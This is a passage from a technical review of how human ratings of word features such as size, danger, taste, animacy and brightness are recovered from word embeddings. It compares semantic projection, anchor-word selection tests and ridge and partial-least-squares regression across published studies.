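| mouse | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Scoring the three animals by "big" alone makes the tiger larger than the horse, and scoring them by "small" alone makes the tiger the smallest and the mouse the largest. Both errors come from the midpoint of the two anchors, a component they share that has nothing to do with size. This shared component is large in real embeddings because "big" and "small" occur in much the same sentences. Subtracting one anchor from the other removes it.

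### Whether a few extreme words carry the result

A high correlation for animal size could come from whales and mice alone. If "huge" often appears near "whale" and "tiny" near "mouse" in the training text, the method might place these two words in line with the ratings but fail to order the goats, dogs and pigs in between.

Grand and colleagues tested whether the method also orders less extreme words, using the 32 significant scales. They removed the highest-rated and lowest-rated words, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until they had removed ten words, which is a fifth of a 50-word category and nearly a third of the animals. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47 and the median order consistency from 73% to 66%, so the method does order the less extreme words, though less well.

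Some drop is inevitable, because a correlation shrinks when the items compared are more alike. The raters also agreed less about the remaining words, with split-half reliability falling from 0.95 to 0.90. Grand and colleagues fitted a statistical model to both declines, found no significant difference between them, and concluded that extreme words help the method only as much as they help people agree. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the method's median correlation fell by 0.14 and the raters' reliability by 0.05, and a test on 32 scales that vary so much could easily miss a real difference. The check also used only scales on which the method had already succeeded.

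### Why counting neighbours produces a scale

The training of GloVe explains most of why projection works. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, begin with a table of counts. The entry X_ik records how often word k occurs within ten words of word i, and nearer occurrences count for more: a word d places away adds 1/d. Each word then gets two vectors, a word vector w and a context vector w̃, and two additional numbers called biases, b and b̃. Training adjusts all of these until, as nearly as possible,

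w_i · w̃_k + b_i + b̃_k = log X_ik

Write this equation once with "big" as word i and "whale" as word k, and once with "small" in place of "big". Subtracting the second from the first gives

(w_big − w_small) · w̃_whale = log (X_big,whale / X_small,whale) − (b_big − b_small)

The left-hand side is the projection of "whale" onto the size axis, before division by the axis's length. The first term on the right is the logarithm of how many times more often "whale" occurs near "big" than near "small". The biases in the last bracket belong to the anchors, so they shift every animal's score by the same amount. The bias for "whale" has cancelled out.

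Suppose that three animals are equally common in a body of text and have these counts:

| Animal | Near "big" | Near "small" | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale | 300 | 20 | 15 | 2.71 |
| dog | 600 | 300 | 2 | 0.69 |
| mouse | 50 | 200 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

"Dog" occurs near "big" more often than "whale" does, because dogs come in many sizes and people often mention which. Ranking by that count alone would make dogs larger than whales. Dividing each word's count near "big" by its count near "small" puts the two animals in the right order, because frequent remarks about size raise both counts and the effect cancels out in the ratio.

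Pennington and colleagues designed GloVe around ratios of this kind, which they illustrate with "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratios were 1.36 and 0.96. They used the difference between two word vectors to represent the ratio because subtraction is the natural way to compare points in a vector space. They also show that word2vec's training objective can be rewritten in terms of the same co-occurrence counts, which helps explain why projection works there too.

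With three anchors at each end, the score averages the logarithms over the anchors. This weakens the influence of phrases unrelated to animal size, such as "big business" and "small print", because each contains only one of the six anchors.

In the GloVe vectors that people download, the relation is only approximate. The equation multiplies a word vector by a context vector, but Pennington and colleagues release the sum of the two, w + w̃, because it does slightly better on their tests. Multiplying out a projection with the summed vectors gives four products:

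- (w_big − w_small) · w̃_whale
- (w̃_big − w̃_small) · w_whale
- (w_big − w_small) · w_whale
- (w̃_big − w̃_small) · w̃_whale

Training fits the first two products to the log ratio, apart from a constant, but doesn't fit the last two to any count. The last two may still be informative, because two word vectors tend to have a high product when the words have similar neighbours. An animal that seldom appears beside "big" could therefore still score high if it appears among the same words as "big".

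The model also fits the table of counts only loosely. With 300 numbers per word, it can't exactly reproduce a table with hundreds of thousands of rows, and training gives the most weight to the most common pairs. A count of 100 or more gets full weight, while a count of 1 gets about 3% of that. Pairs that never occur together make up 75% to 95% of the table and get no weight, because zero has no logarithm. If "wasp" never occurs near "huge", training doesn't directly keep the product of their vectors low, so the product depends on what the model has learned from each word's other neighbours.

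The counts record only how often words appear near each other. A sentence about a big cat that caught a mouse adds to the count for "mouse" near "big", and "the snake is not dangerous" adds to the count for "snake" near "dangerous". A high danger score in GloVe therefore means roughly that the word appears near "dangerous" more often than near "safe", for whatever reason.

### Choosing the anchor words

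Adding a second low anchor, "little" at (2, 1), changes the answer in the two-number example. The line from "little" to "big" is (0, 2), which is at 45 degrees to the line from "small" to "big".

| Anchors | horse | tiger | mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "big" against "small" | 3.54 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| "big" against "little" | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| "big" against both | 3.13 | 4.02 | 0.45 |

The tiger is now larger than the horse, and nothing in the vectors shows which of the three axes is best.

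Grand and colleagues chose their anchors by intuition and averaged over nine lines so that no single word would matter too much. The lines for one feature differed considerably. The cosine between one line and the mean of the other eight averaged 0.533, compared with 0.095 between one line and the mean of the lines for a different feature. This comparison overstates the agreement, because the nine lines for a feature share their endpoints. Six anchor vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, would already give a cosine of 0.43 between one line and the mean of the other eight.

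The most thorough study of anchor choice comes from research on social bias, where researchers use axes such as male–female to measure stereotypes in text and call the anchors seeds. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 sets of seeds from 18 highly cited papers. In seven of the papers, at least some of the sets came from earlier bias research. Some sets already contained the association they were supposed to help measure. For example, one set for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether domestic work leans female would come out positive partly because those words are female.

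To see how much the choice of word set matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether women are portrayed more negatively in reviews of romance novels or in reviews of history and biography. They trained word2vec on each kind of review and measured how close six published sets of female words lay to a vector for unpleasantness. The sets gave similar results for the romance reviews but very different ones for history and biography, so the scholar could find a large difference between the genres or no clear difference, depending on which set she used. They found similar variation in a large word2vec model of news text, so small training texts were not the only cause.

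The anchors for danger could cause similar problems. "Calm" describes temperament as well as safety, so an excitable but harmless animal might score as more dangerous than it is. "Deadly" often appears with words for diseases and weapons. Neither anchor is exactly a mistake, but using "risky" and "tame" instead would measure something slightly different.

Antoniak and Mimno propose a test called coherence. It ranks every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with the axis, takes the average rank of the anchors at each end, and scales the difference between the two averages to lie between 0 and 1. A good axis should place the two sets of anchors far apart. A set of male and female family words scored 0.909. Two lists of American surnames, meant to stand for Black and white people, scored 0.050, probably because "Harris" and "Robinson" were on both lists.

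Low coherence reveals sets that fail to separate, but high coherence doesn't show that an axis measures the intended feature. Antoniak and Mimno also generated sets by picking a random word and its four nearest neighbours. One result paired "mile", "miles", "yards", "yard" and "feet" with "example", "instance", "purposes", "explanation" and "shorthand". Its coherence was 1.000 after rounding, higher than that of any published pair, though the two sets are not opposites.

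The anchors also help build the axis on which the test judges them, which gives them an advantage. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) describes a test from Lucy and colleagues (2022) that removes this advantage. It leaves out one anchor, builds the axis from the rest, and checks whether the missing word falls nearer to its own end. If "little" landed among the big words on an axis built from the other five size anchors, a researcher would have good reason to drop it. But "yards" would presumably pass when set against words like "example", because it resembles the other units of length.

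A third approach compares the directions of the anchor pairs. Boutyline and Johnston (2023) call their measure PairDir, and it captures how nearly parallel the difference vectors are. They report that it "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics in explaining axis accuracy". Cultural Cartography's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a software tutorial, reproduces one of their examples, a soft–hard axis with eight pairs:

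| Pair | PairDir |
|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.297 |
| softest–hardest | 0.256 |
| softer–harder | 0.229 |
| supple–tough | 0.192 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.144 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.124 |
| mushy–solid | 0.110 |
| delicate–dense | −0.004 |
| average | 0.169 |

The pair "delicate" and "dense" has a direction almost unrelated to the others because the two words are not opposites. The high scores near the top of the table add little independent evidence that the axis is right, since "soft", "softer" and "softest" are forms of one word and their lines are bound to run in similar directions.

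Boutyline and Johnston use the measure to find replacements. They put each of about 100,000 words in place of "delicate", keep the 100 that score highest, and read through them for a sensible opposite of "dense". The words must be read because a high-scoring word may not be a sensible opposite. When Cultural Cartography tried 100 random words in the same position, "vomitous" scored highest, at 0.057.

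None of these tests uses ratings, so a researcher can run them before seeing how well an axis predicts anything. A researcher who tries twenty sets of anchors for danger and reports the one that best matches the ratings is fitting the axis to the ratings, even though the method has no training step. It is safer to choose several reasonable sets in advance and report how much their scores vary.

An axis can also pass every test and still misplace particular words. Erk and Apidianaki projected the animals from the 52-scale study and found that the size axis put "bee" and "ant" too high, perhaps because people write about large colonies and huge swarms, where the adjective describes the group and not the insect. Better anchor words may not fix such an error, but human ratings can, and Erk and Apidianaki use them to adjust the axis.

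## Fitting a direction to the ratings, and which features it recovers

Semantic projection builds its axis without using the ratings, so it cannot correct an axis that puts "ant" among the larger animals. Regression uses the ratings to find a direction along which the positions of the rated words match people's judgments, and then uses that direction to predict ratings for other words.

### Least squares and ridge regression

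Least squares chooses the weights w and the constant c of a linear readout to make the squared errors on the rated words as small as possible:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − c)²

Here yᵢ is the human rating of word i and xᵢ is its vector.

This works well when there are many more words than weights. But a static embedding usually has 300 entries and a vector from a large language model can have 5,000, while Grand and colleagues had ratings for only 34 animals. With at least as many weights as words, some set of weights will almost always reproduce every rating exactly, whatever the ratings are. Erk and Apidianaki showed this with the ratings from the projection study. They fitted a direction to all the ratings on each scale and got a perfect fit every time, even after they made the ratings meaningless by shuffling them among the words.

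An exact fit can also give absurd predictions for new words. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, and people rate "wolf", at (2, 1), 5 points above average for danger and "jackal", at (2, 1.1), 4 points above. The vectors are almost the same, and the one-point difference in ratings may be noise. The only weights that match both ratings exactly are 7.5 and −10. They predict a rating of −2.5 for "fox", at (1, 1), so a fox would be less dangerous than the average animal.

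Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty for large weights:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − c)² + λ (w₁² + … + w_d²)

The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy on the rated words to give up in return for smaller weights. Leaving out the constant to keep the arithmetic short, the three animals come out as follows:

| Method | Weights | wolf | jackal | fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | | 5 | 4 | unknown |
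| Least squares | (7.5, −10) | 5 | 4 | −2.5 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (1.63, 0.80) | 4.05 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | (0.89, 0.46) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 1.36 |

With λ = 1, ridge regression no longer reproduces the ratings and predicts a slightly higher rating for the jackal than for the wolf, but its prediction for the fox is reasonable. A larger λ pulls every prediction closer to the average, and with a very large λ the regression would predict the average for every animal.

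The ridge penalty also makes the fitted direction a weighted sum of the rated words' vectors, measured from their mean. Suppose a danger direction is fitted to 34 animals. If the vectors for "dangerous" and "safe" differ along some dimension on which those animals don't vary, the fitted direction can't include that dimension.

### Choosing the penalty

The usual way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one that best predicts words left out of the fitting. But the best of several scores is partly luck, so nested cross-validation chooses the penalty on some words and calculates the score on others. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, used it to predict ratings of 2,859 Mandarin words:

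1. Divide the words into ten parts and set one part aside.
2. Use cross-validation within the other nine parts to choose the penalty.
3. Fit the regression on those nine parts with that penalty, and predict the ratings of the words set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the ten parts in turn, so that every word gets one prediction.

The penalty may differ from one round to the next. The final score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty. Any choice of layer or method for extracting the vectors also belongs in step 2.

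In *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) used partial least squares, which first reduces the embedding to a few combinations of entries that vary together with the ratings and then fits weights only to those combinations. Like a ridge penalty, this limits how freely the method can fit noise. They chose the number of combinations, 30, by testing on a fifth of their words, and then scored the method on all the words, including that fifth. The overlap could have inflated the scores, but probably not by much, since anything from 30 to 50 combinations worked about equally well.

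The same study also ran the procedure on random vectors of 300 numbers, which contain no information about the words. Its predictions for new words were much worse than guessing the average rating, with an R² of −0.73. Testing on words left out of the fitting showed that the method had fit noise in the training words, even though it was limited to 30 combinations.

### What a fitted direction leaves open

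An axis from "safe" to "dangerous" can fail, but its anchor words make clear what it is supposed to measure. A regression on danger ratings uses any combination of embedding entries that predicts them, so an animal's diet, habitat or frequency in the news could each contribute to the score without being detectable from it. Category membership is often the easiest of these shortcuts for the regression to use.

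Correlated ratings cause a similar problem. Among the Mandarin words, ratings for taste and smell correlated at 0.81, and ratings for leg and torso actions at 0.87. A direction fitted to taste would therefore predict smell fairly well, so good scores on two such scales are partly the same result. A language model also may not use the direction that best predicts the ratings.

Fitting has the practical advantage that its predictions, unlike projection scores, are on the raters' scale. If a regression predicts 4.2 for an animal that people rated 4.5, the error is 0.3 points.

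Regression is likely to score higher than projection when it has thousands of rated words to learn from, but it may score lower with a few dozen.

### Combining the anchors with the ratings

Erk and Apidianaki compared projection, fitting, and combinations of the two on the scales from the projection study. Their fitting method looks for a direction f along which each word's position is a straight-line function of its rating. The quantity it minimises, or loss, is

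J_f = Σ (xᵢ · f − a yᵢ − b)²

where a and b are constants that convert ratings into positions. There is no penalty on f, so this is not ridge regression. To bring in the anchors, they add a second loss that is small when f points the same way as the semantic axis d:

J_d = 1 − cosine(d, f)

The combined loss is α J_f + (1 − α) J_d, where α sets the balance between fitting the ratings and staying close to the axis. Many directions fit a few dozen ratings equally well, and J_d acts much like a penalty that favours those closest to the axis. The best version also uses the anchor words as extra rated words. For example, "dangerous" gets a rating just beyond that of the most dangerous animal, and "safe" gets one just beyond that of the least dangerous.

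They set aside six scales for choosing settings such as α and tested on the other 50 scales with five-fold cross-validation. Each test fold has only ten of the 50 words, so they scored the results with a measure they call extended pairwise rank accuracy. It counts the pairs of test words that ordinary pairwise order consistency uses, plus pairs made of one test word and one of the 40 training words. This raises the number of pairs from 45 to 445.

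| Embedding | Projection alone | Fitting alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| BERT Large | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Random scores got 0.49, and ranking words by how common they are got 0.58, so fitting alone did worse than word frequency with all three embeddings. The average over 50 scales hides large differences between them:

| Scale | Projection alone | Fitting alone | Both |
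|---|---|---|---|
| sports by speed | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| animals by intelligence | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| clothing by wealth | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| animals by danger | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| weather by danger | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| first names by gender | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The combination beat projection on all 50 scales. It gained an average of 27.3 points on the fifth of the scales where projection did worst, and 1.7 points on the fifth where projection did best. Erk and Apidianaki conclude that human ratings help most when the anchors work badly.

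Part of this gain probably comes from the extended measure itself. Suppose four training animals have ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the fitted direction reproduces their order, as it easily can with hundreds of weights. A test animal has a true rating of 1.5, but the method has no useful information about it and puts it in the middle, at 3. The test animal is then in the right order with the animals rated 1, 4 and 5 and in the wrong order only with the one rated 2, so three of the four pairs are right. With many training words, putting every test word in the middle gets 75% of the pairs of a test word and a training word right on average, and putting it at a random place among the training words gets 67%. Projection doesn't fit the training words, so its chance level remains 50%. The researchers checked that the extended measure closely tracks the ordinary one, but only for projection.

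This would explain why the combined scores in the table are all between 0.78 and 0.87, even for scales where projection did no better than chance. It would also explain why fitting alone scored close to 50%. With GloVe, its typical squared error was 113 on ratings with a standard deviation of 1, so its predictions were often ten standard deviations off. A test word with a predicted rating that far from the rest ranks above or below every training word, so on average it is in the right order with half of them.

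The squared errors are a better guide to the real gain. Guessing the average rating for every word would give an error of about 1. The combined method did a little better with GloVe, with a median error of 0.7. With BERT and RoBERTa the errors were 2.0 and 1.9, about what random draws from the distribution of human ratings would give. The scores of 0.71 and 0.69 for these two embeddings are therefore weak evidence that the method learned anything from the ratings.

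Erk and Apidianaki print two full rankings of words that they left out of the fitting, animals by size and clothes by wealth. Counting only pairs of test words in these lists removes the advantage. For the animals, projection orders 63% of the pairs correctly and the combined method 82%. Adding the ratings moves "bee" from seventh smallest of the 13 animals to second smallest, and "ant" from eleventh to sixth. For the clothes, projection orders 79% correctly and the combined method 73%, partly because the combined method places "sweatshirt", which people rated lowest, in the middle. Two lists are too few to measure the average gain, but they suggest that ratings improve some axes and make others worse.

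The failure of fitting alone also doesn't show that regression in general would fail. Erk and Apidianaki suspect that the embeddings have too many dimensions for so few ratings, which is reasonable for 34 animals. But fitting alone also scored only 0.59 for word complexity and 0.53 for formality, where they had more than 900 training words for 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. The loss may also be a reason. If f, a and b are all very small, J_f is close to zero whatever the ratings are, so fitting can reach a low loss without learning anything. They did not try ridge regression, which has neither problem.

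### Decoding the 65 Binder attributes

Researchers need ratings of the same words on many scales to find out which kinds of features a regression recovers. Chersoni and colleagues used Binder's 65 scales and 534 of his words. They trained eight kinds of static embedding on the same 3.9 billion tokens of web text and Wikipedia, and also used averaged contextual embeddings from BERT and ELMo. For each word, they fitted a partial least squares regression to the other 533 and used it to predict the word's 65 ratings.

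The average rank correlation between predicted and human ratings was 0.77 for both BERT and a version of word2vec that learned from grammatical relations instead of neighbouring words. GloVe was the weakest embedding at 0.69, and random vectors scored −0.01. BERT and ELMo recovered the same kinds of features as the static embeddings, so the researchers suggest that contextual embeddings mainly help to tell apart different uses of a word.

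Predictions were best for the scales about thinking, causes, social life and taste. They were somewhat worse for touch and other bodily sensations than for the abstract scales, and the scales about space and time were hard to predict. Even so, no group of scales was close to unpredictable, and most group averages were between about 0.65 and 0.9.

Prediction quality also varied widely within groups, so a scale's group is only a rough guide to how well an embedding will predict it. Among the visual scales, the embeddings predicted colour, shape and motion well, Fast much better than Slow, and Bright and Dark poorly. Negative emotions were easier to predict than positive ones, perhaps because people write about bad moods online more often than good ones.

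Chersoni and colleagues' good scores for emotion conflict with earlier work. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) also trained a mapping from text-based vectors to Binder's ratings and tested it on words left out of the training. Social and cognitive features were again the easiest to predict, but emotional ones were less predictable. Both studies used essentially the same words and ratings, so the difference must come from the vectors or the fitting. Chersoni and colleagues had higher scores throughout, which they think may be due to their training text.

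The fitting method can change which features seem easiest to predict. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) compared partial least squares with a small neural network, which can also fit nonlinear relationships. Partial least squares was best at predicting the features people list for things, from the norms of McRae and Buchanan, while the network was better at predicting Binder's ratings. A low score from a linear readout may therefore mean only that the embedding encodes the feature nonlinearly.

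### Taste and smell under three scores

Studies seem to disagree about how well embeddings predict ratings of taste and smell. Chen and colleagues had 378 people rate 3,000 Mandarin words on the same six senses and five body parts as the Lancaster norms. Ridge regression on static embeddings predicted these ratings with an average rank correlation of 0.62, ranging from 0.78 for vision to 0.39 for taste, with smell also among the lowest. But Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, reached the opposite conclusion for English. They predicted the Lancaster ratings of 34,110 words and phrases from word2vec, GloVe and BERT vectors, using either a word's five nearest neighbours or a small neural network. Their squared errors were lowest for taste and smell and highest for vision and hearing.

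The two studies differ in language, vectors and fitting method, but the difference in scoring alone could produce the reversal. In the Mandarin norms, people rated over 80% of the words below 1 out of 5 for taste, and likewise for smell. The standard deviation of the ratings was 0.72 for taste and 0.94 for vision. Guessing the average rating for every word would give a mean squared error of about 0.52 for taste and 0.89 for vision, so taste would seem easier to predict even without using the vectors. Squared errors can be compared between scales only after dividing them by the variance of each scale, as R² does.

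Gupta and colleagues found real information in the vectors. Averaged over all 11 scales, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the error was 0.028 for guessing the average and about 0.016 for the neural network with any of the three embeddings, roughly 40% lower. But the squared errors don't support the comparison between senses.

The rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it gives equal weight to every difference in order, including differences among words that have no taste at all. Suppose a method predicts the taste of six words:

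| Word | Human rating | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| lemon | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| bread | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| idea | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| chair | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| law | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Tuesday | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The Pearson correlation is above 0.99, but the rank correlation is only 0.49, because the method puts the four words for things without a taste in the wrong order. With 20 raters, one rater choosing 1 instead of 0 moves a word's average by 0.05, so the order of such words is mostly noise.

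Chen and colleagues also found that taste and smell had fairly high R² values but the lowest rank correlations. They attribute this to both the skewed ratings and the ridge penalty, which they argue pulls predictions towards the average until the differences in order disappear. The penalty is a less convincing explanation, because pulling all predictions towards the average by the same proportion doesn't change their order. Ridge regression does shrink some directions more than others, which could change the order, but the skewed ratings would lower the rank correlation under any method.

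Evidence from a very different method supports this. Conde and colleagues asked language models for ratings directly and got much higher Pearson than rank correlations for taste and smell, but not for the other senses. Their study used no embedding or ridge penalty, so the distribution of the ratings is a more likely cause. They recommend always reporting both correlations.

Low reliability, as usually measured, doesn't explain the low score for taste either. In the Mandarin norms, taste had the highest reliability of all 11 scales (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95) and actions with the head the lowest (0.70). But alpha depends heavily on the few words with strong tastes, which people easily agree on. The rank correlation between two halves of the raters would give a better ceiling for a rank correlation, and it would probably be much lower for taste.

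### Whether word vectors contain animacy

Westbury (2023), in *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?*, found little sign of animacy in word2vec embeddings, although whether something is alive seems a basic feature of meaning. He took 1,196 nouns that people had rated from non-living to living on a seven-point scale, and used half to build a model and half to check it. He converted the word2vec vectors into 300 principal components, which carry the same information as the original entries but are uncorrelated and ordered by how much the vocabulary varies along them.

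Westbury tested each component separately against the ratings, kept the 29 most strongly related to them, and then dropped the weakest one at a time until four were left. These four explained 12.5% of the variation in ratings for the first half of the words. For the second half, the model's predictions correlated at −0.02 with the ratings. He concludes that patterns of word use do not strongly encode whether something is alive.

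A simpler model did better on the same words. It scored each noun by its cosine with the vectors for category names, of which "animal", "bacteria", "insect" and "plant" proved useful. It explained 26.7% of the variation in the first half and 23.7% in the second. In a dictionary of 67,717 words, it rated "animal", "insect", "rodent" and "owl" among the most alive. But it separated people from objects poorly. Words such as "mother" and "professor" averaged 55 out of 100 and artefacts averaged 50, whereas human ratings averaged 93 and 17.

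Both models used the same word2vec vectors, and the second succeeded, so the vectors do contain information about being alive. The first must have failed because of the method used to extract that information. Suppose a direction for being alive were spread evenly over 100 of the 300 components. Each of those components would then have a correlation of only 0.1 with it. With 598 words, a correlation of 0.1 is too weak to pass the test that Westbury used to select components, so his procedure would miss the direction, while a regression on all 300 components could find it. Consistent with this, 92 of the 300 components were significantly related to the ratings at the 5% level before he selected any, when chance alone would produce about 15.

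Chersoni and colleagues tested a similar distinction with a linear classifier that used the whole vector to label nouns as animate or inanimate. They held back 152 of the 810 nouns for testing. Classifiers using word2vec, GloVe or FastText vectors got between 94% and 98% right, compared with 83% for always answering "animate". Older embeddings made by compressing tables of counts scored between 74% and 86%, so the information isn't equally accessible in every static embedding.

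The two studies asked different questions, and sorting nouns into two groups is easier than predicting how alive people think a virus or a ghost is. The ratings also cause some of Westbury's difficulty. In a smaller set of 72 words, which people rated for "animacy" from 1 to 100, giraffes and babies scored about 50, roughly the same as balls and snow. A model with two components explained 57% of the variation in that set, but when Westbury applied it to the dictionary, the words it rated most animate included "disclaims", "republication" and "barriers". He had almost certainly fitted noise, because he had only 72 words and 300 components to choose from. The two sets of ratings correlate at only 0.60 on the 50 words they share, so people seem to understand "animate" and "living" differently.

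### Whether abstract features are easier than sensory ones

Many researchers expect embeddings to predict abstract and emotional features better than sensory ones. People learn what "justice" means mostly through language but learn what a lemon tastes like by eating one, so text should contain more of the first kind of knowledge. The high scores for thinking, causes and social life on Binder's scales fit this expectation, as does Conde and colleagues' finding that language models' own ratings match people's better on Glasgow scales such as valence and concreteness than on the Lancaster senses. Models trained on images as well as text were no better at rating vision than models trained only on text.

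Other results fit the expectation less well. In the Mandarin study, vision was the best-predicted of all 11 scales. On Binder's scales, colour, shape, motion and loudness were predicted well. Taste was among the best-predicted of Binder's scales but the worst-predicted in the Mandarin study, even though both used rank correlations. The choice of words may explain this difference. More than half of Binder's words name concrete objects, so taste probably varies more across his list than across the Mandarin study's 3,000 common words, of which only 70 have taste as their strongest scale.

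Prompting and regression also measure different things. Prompting tests whether a model gives ratings close to people's when asked, and a model may do this badly even if a regression could recover the ratings from its vectors. So low agreement between prompted and human ratings of the senses is not evidence that embeddings lack sensory information. Conde and colleagues also left out the Lancaster scales for actions, because the instructions to human raters included pictures of body parts, which most of the models could not take as input.

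A more general explanation for the high scores on both abstract and visual scales may be that both mostly separate abstract words from concrete ones. People rate "irony" high for thinking and low for vision, and do the reverse for "chair". Embeddings separate these two kinds of word easily. In one test by Chersoni and colleagues, classifiers using word2vec, GloVe or FastText vectors sorted all 51 test nouns correctly into concrete and abstract. A regression could then predict both thinking and vision ratings fairly well from concreteness alone, without any information about what particular things look like. The same explanation could apply to the Mandarin ratings, because nearly half the words had vision as their strongest sense and most of the rest had sensations inside the body, which people associate with abstract and emotional words.

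A fair comparison between kinds of feature would use the same words, vectors and fitting method for all of them, divide each score by the reliability ceiling for its scale, and test predictions within categories as well as across the whole vocabulary. The studies of Binder's ratings come closest because their scales share one list of words, but that list has only 126 nouns for living things. As with the Glasgow size scale, a good score for Large or Harm over the whole list would be weak evidence of how well animals can be ordered on that scale from their vectors.

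## Words in context and whole sentences

A knife in a kitchen drawer is less dangerous than a knife in a fight, but a static embedding has only one vector for "knife", and most published norms have only one rating. People can also rate a word in a particular phrase, or a whole sentence. To predict these ratings, a readout needs vectors that reflect how words combine.

### What an average leaves out

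An average of static word vectors ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. Any readout, whether linear or a neural network, must therefore give them the same rating.

A linear readout of an average has another limit, which applies even when the words differ. Its prediction for a sentence is just the average of its predictions for the words:

w · (x₁ + … + x_n) / n + c = [(w · x₁ + c) + … + (w · x_n + c)] / n

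Each word contributes the same amount whatever words surround it, so "not" would have to shift the danger ratings of "not dangerous" and "not safe" in the same direction.

Human ratings don't add up in this way. Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025), in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, used ratings from an earlier experiment by Solomon and Thompson-Schill, in which 100 people judged the brightness of things on a slider from white (0) to black (1):

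| Thing | "light" | "dark" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| paint | 0.112 | 0.867 | 0.755 |
| charcoal | 0.565 | 0.930 | 0.365 |

The choice between "light" and "dark" matters about twice as much for paint as for charcoal, which is dark anyway. A linear readout of averaged word vectors would have to predict the same difference for both nouns, because the noun's contribution cancels when we subtract the prediction for "light paint" from the prediction for "dark paint".

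In ordinary text, readers can usually work out who did what without knowing the word order. Given "dog", "bone" and "chewed", anyone can guess which noun is the subject. A method that ignores order can therefore do well on sentences from a newspaper, and its errors would show up only on reversed sentences such as "the bone chewed the dog".

### Vectors that depend on the surrounding words

The contextual embedding of the word "knife" is the natural choice for decoding a rating of the knife itself. If the model processes text from left to right, the context has to come before the word, because the vector for "knife" in "the knife was in the kitchen drawer" can't reflect where the knife is.

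For a rating of the whole scene, a researcher can average the contextual embeddings of all the words (mean pooling). Unlike an average of static vectors, this average can depend on word order, because each word's vector reflects the words around it. The researcher can instead use the vector of the special marker that BERT puts before its input.

A sentence encoder is a model trained specifically to produce sentence embeddings. Sentence-BERT models, the best-known family, start from a model such as BERT and are trained further on pairs of sentences. Each pair is usually labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The model embeds the two sentences separately, and a classifier predicts the label from the two embeddings. Training therefore favours embeddings that reflect the differences in meaning that the labels depend on.

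### Rating a word beside another word

Few norms rate the same word in several contexts. One set, by van Dantzig and colleagues, has 774 pairs of a property and an object, with two objects for each property. For each pair, people rated from 0 to 5 how much they would experience the property in that object through each of five senses. "Abrasive" scored 4.81 for touch with "sandpaper" but 2.37 with "lava". A readout that uses one vector for "abrasive" must predict the same touch rating for both. Its best prediction is the mean, 3.59, which is off by 1.22 in each case.

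Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, gave each pair to BERT Large, took the vector for the property word, and trained a small neural network to predict the ratings. For comparison, they used a static embedding, and also the average of the two BERT vectors that a property had with its two objects. Their R² scores on pairs left out of the training were:

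| Sense | Static | BERT, averaged over both objects | BERT, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| vision | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| hearing | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| touch | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| taste | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| smell | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| average | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

(Turton and colleagues report 0.523 for the static average, but their five scores average 0.47.) The averaged vector is the same for both objects, so most of the gain in the last column should come from differences between the contexts. It's less clear what the network learned. BERT's vector for "abrasive" beside "sandpaper" probably includes information about sandpaper, and the network could predict a high touch rating from that alone. Giving the network the static vectors of both words would be a useful comparison.

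Context also improved predictions of single-word ratings by excluding irrelevant meanings. Turton and colleagues first predicted Binder's 65 scales from BERT vectors averaged over 250 random sentences per word, and got an average R² of 0.68 with BERT Large. They then picked ten sentences per word that matched the meaning its ratings implied, so that sentences about weapons did not affect the vector for "arm". The average R² rose to 0.73. Using the human ratings to choose the sentences may have raised the score a little.

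Carter and colleagues tested whether a context that names the feature would help. They predicted the brightness of nouns from word2vec and from BERT's last layer. They either averaged a noun's BERT vector over about 250 sentences or read it from a prompt such as "the color of charcoal". They used 42 nouns from Solomon and Thompson-Schill, who had chosen things with a characteristic brightness, and 274 concrete nouns from Binder's list. For the Binder nouns they also predicted how relevant shape is to each thing, with the prompt "the shape of". They trained a small neural network on nine tenths of the nouns at a time and tested it on the rest. The scores below are squared correlations between predicted and human ratings:

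| Vector for the noun | Brightness, 42 chosen nouns | Brightness, Binder nouns | Shape, Binder nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
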